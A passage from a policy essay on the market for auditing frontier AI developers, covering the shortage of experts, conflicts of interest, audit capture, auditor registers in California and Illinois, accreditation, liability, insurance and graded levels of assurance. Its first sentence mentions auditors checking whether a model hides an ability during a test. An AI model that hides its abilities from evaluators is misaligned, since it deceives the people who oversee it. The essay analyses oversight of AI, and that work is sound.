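AI developers hire the same people their auditors would need. A researcher who can tell whether a model is hiding an ability during a test can work for OpenAI, for an evaluator such as Apollo Research or for an accounting firm, and OpenAI can probably pay the most. Platforms also compete with their auditors for data scientists, but many more people can test a recommender system than test a frontier model for dangerous abilities.

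Rules against conflicts of interest make the shortage worse. In California, a registered auditor may not assign people to audit anything they were responsible for at the client within the previous 12 months. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people moving in either direction between the industry and its auditors. These would make audits more credible, but they might deter experts who expect to return to a developer from taking auditing jobs.

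However, the total number of experts needed is small. If each audit took ten safety experts, five audits would take at most 50 people. This makes the barrier easier to overcome than the required skills suggest, at least while the law covers only a handful of companies.

Sharing experts between audits would be difficult because the clients are direct competitors. An expert who had just read Anthropic's unreleased safety tests could use that knowledge while auditing OpenAI. Illinois lets developers require auditors to do the review on the premises and forbid them to take notes or copy documents. This should reduce leaks, but auditors will still remember some of what they read. A large accounting firm can use separate teams for competing clients, but a specialist firm with 20 employees may have only one team, and so perhaps only one frontier client.

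Losing that client would be more serious than losing a platform. A specialist that audits two of the 28 designated services can approach 26 others if one leaves. If it audits two of five developers, it can approach only three others, and each probably has an auditor already. The theory of audit capture described earlier therefore applies more strongly to audits of developers, because an auditor that writes a harsh report could lose a large part of its possible market. An accounting firm has less to fear because it can also sell certifications of AI agents and many other services.

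Developers depend on their auditors too. If only three firms could credibly audit a frontier developer and two had conflicts of interest, the third could insist on higher fees or better access. Evaluators now get non-public information mostly through private contracts, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of their work. The Illinois law removes one source of pressure by giving auditors a legal right to everything they reasonably need and requiring the developer to publish the report, although an auditor can still lose the next contract.

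### Licensing and accrediting auditors

Technology trade groups opposed the Illinois audits as premature, arguing that there were no certified auditors, agreed methods or settled safety standards. One of them was the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose European branch had warned in 2023 that strict DSA audits might deter auditors. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights replies that everyone has until 2028 to prepare, that the audit is fairly modest, and that the law will encourage firms to develop the skills.

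The first round of DSA audits supports part of that reply, since every service found an auditor by the deadline. But most of the work went to established accounting firms. If Illinois's law works the same way, developers will easily get a signed report, but it will be unclear how much the auditor understood.

An official list of qualified auditors might help newcomers. A developer that hired an unfamiliar specialist for an Illinois audit could cite the specialist's California status as evidence of competence. California is to consider an applicant's technical staff, methods for measuring risk and independence from clients before awarding that status, and it can withdraw the status for misconduct or poor cybersecurity. Universities and non-profits can apply, as well as companies.

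The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the register while the bill was pending. Its representative, Laura Bennett, told legislators that a register without objective standards would lead to inconsistent audits and create distrust, according to a hearing summary by Citizen Portal. This criticism is fair for a list that any firm can join by sending in paperwork, because clients may mistake registration for approval. It applies less to the voluntary status, for which the state must first develop criteria.

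Registration could also favour accountants. The state estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run (California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025)). If 100 auditors registered and their fees covered the whole cost, each would pay $50,000 to $100,000 a year. That would be a trivial expense for EY, but for a small firm it could equal much of an expert's salary. The law as passed also exempts licensed accountants from some of its reporting and independence rules if they meet certain conditions. The exemption is sensible because the state accountancy board already supervises them, but it leaves specialist firms with more new paperwork than their largest competitors.

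Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and separate endorsements for different specialities. A security company could then qualify to check how a developer protects its models without proving that it understands biological risks. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of American listed companies. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

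Such a body would do most to correct a weakness of the DSA, under which FTI and Holistic AI audit without the supervision that accountants face. It would be hard to staff, because the inspectors would have to understand frontier AI at least as well as the auditors and would come from the same small group of experts. With only five or ten audits a year, a shortage of 20 people would matter.

An easier step would be for Illinois's emergency management agency to issue non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests. Firms deciding whether to bid would at least learn how the agency interprets "generally accepted auditing standards" in a field with hardly any written standards.

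### Liability protection, insurance and payment

Legal protection could attract firms that would otherwise fear a ruinous claim. Brundage and colleagues recommend "safe harbors" that would protect good-faith research and auditing from liability, but only for auditors that follow established best practices. They also want to avoid a liability gap, in which victims have nobody to sue. This is a danger if an auditor escapes liability because it followed the rules and the developer escapes it because it passed the audit.

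California chose a weaker rule that helps developers more than auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court can treat an audit done to an identified standard as relevant evidence, but the audit does not settle the case. Since a favourable report may help them in court, developers have a reason to buy audits voluntarily, which would enlarge the market, but also a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

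Insurance could discourage developers from shopping for lenient auditors. An insurer that has to pay for a disaster wants to know whether the developer is careful, and it loses money if the auditor was too lenient. Underwriters Laboratories is a precedent. An insurance investigator founded it in Chicago in 1894 to test electrical products that were causing fires. Brundage and colleagues ask governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from ordinary policies, and to require explicit cover from frontier developers that want public contracts. But an insurer is liable only up to its policy limit, so if it covers $50 million of a possible $1 billion loss, it has much less reason than society to pay for a thorough audit.

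The same paper urges research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. In the meantime, it recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms, so that developers can't bargain for an easy audit. It also suggests that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of how good the audits are. Developers would then help fund the checks on their own auditors, so someone else would need to choose the assessors. With only a handful of audits a year, public money could pay for all the audits, probably for less than the €70 million a year that the 28 DSA audits might cost.

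Graded levels of assurance would let some firms start with easier work. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels. At the first, which matches the best current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It requires more confidential information and an examination of the whole company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. At the fourth, the auditor could rule out material deception by the company.

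An evaluator such as METR could probably offer the first level sooner than the second, because for the second it would need people who can examine management and internal controls. An accounting firm would have the opposite problem. The levels would make clear what each needs to add, but they could also confuse the public, as Meta's description of its DSA results shows. A developer that passed a first-level audit could truthfully advertise that independent experts had checked its safety, and most customers would not ask at what level. Illinois has not set a level, so the choice depends on the developer, its auditor and whatever standards the auditor follows.
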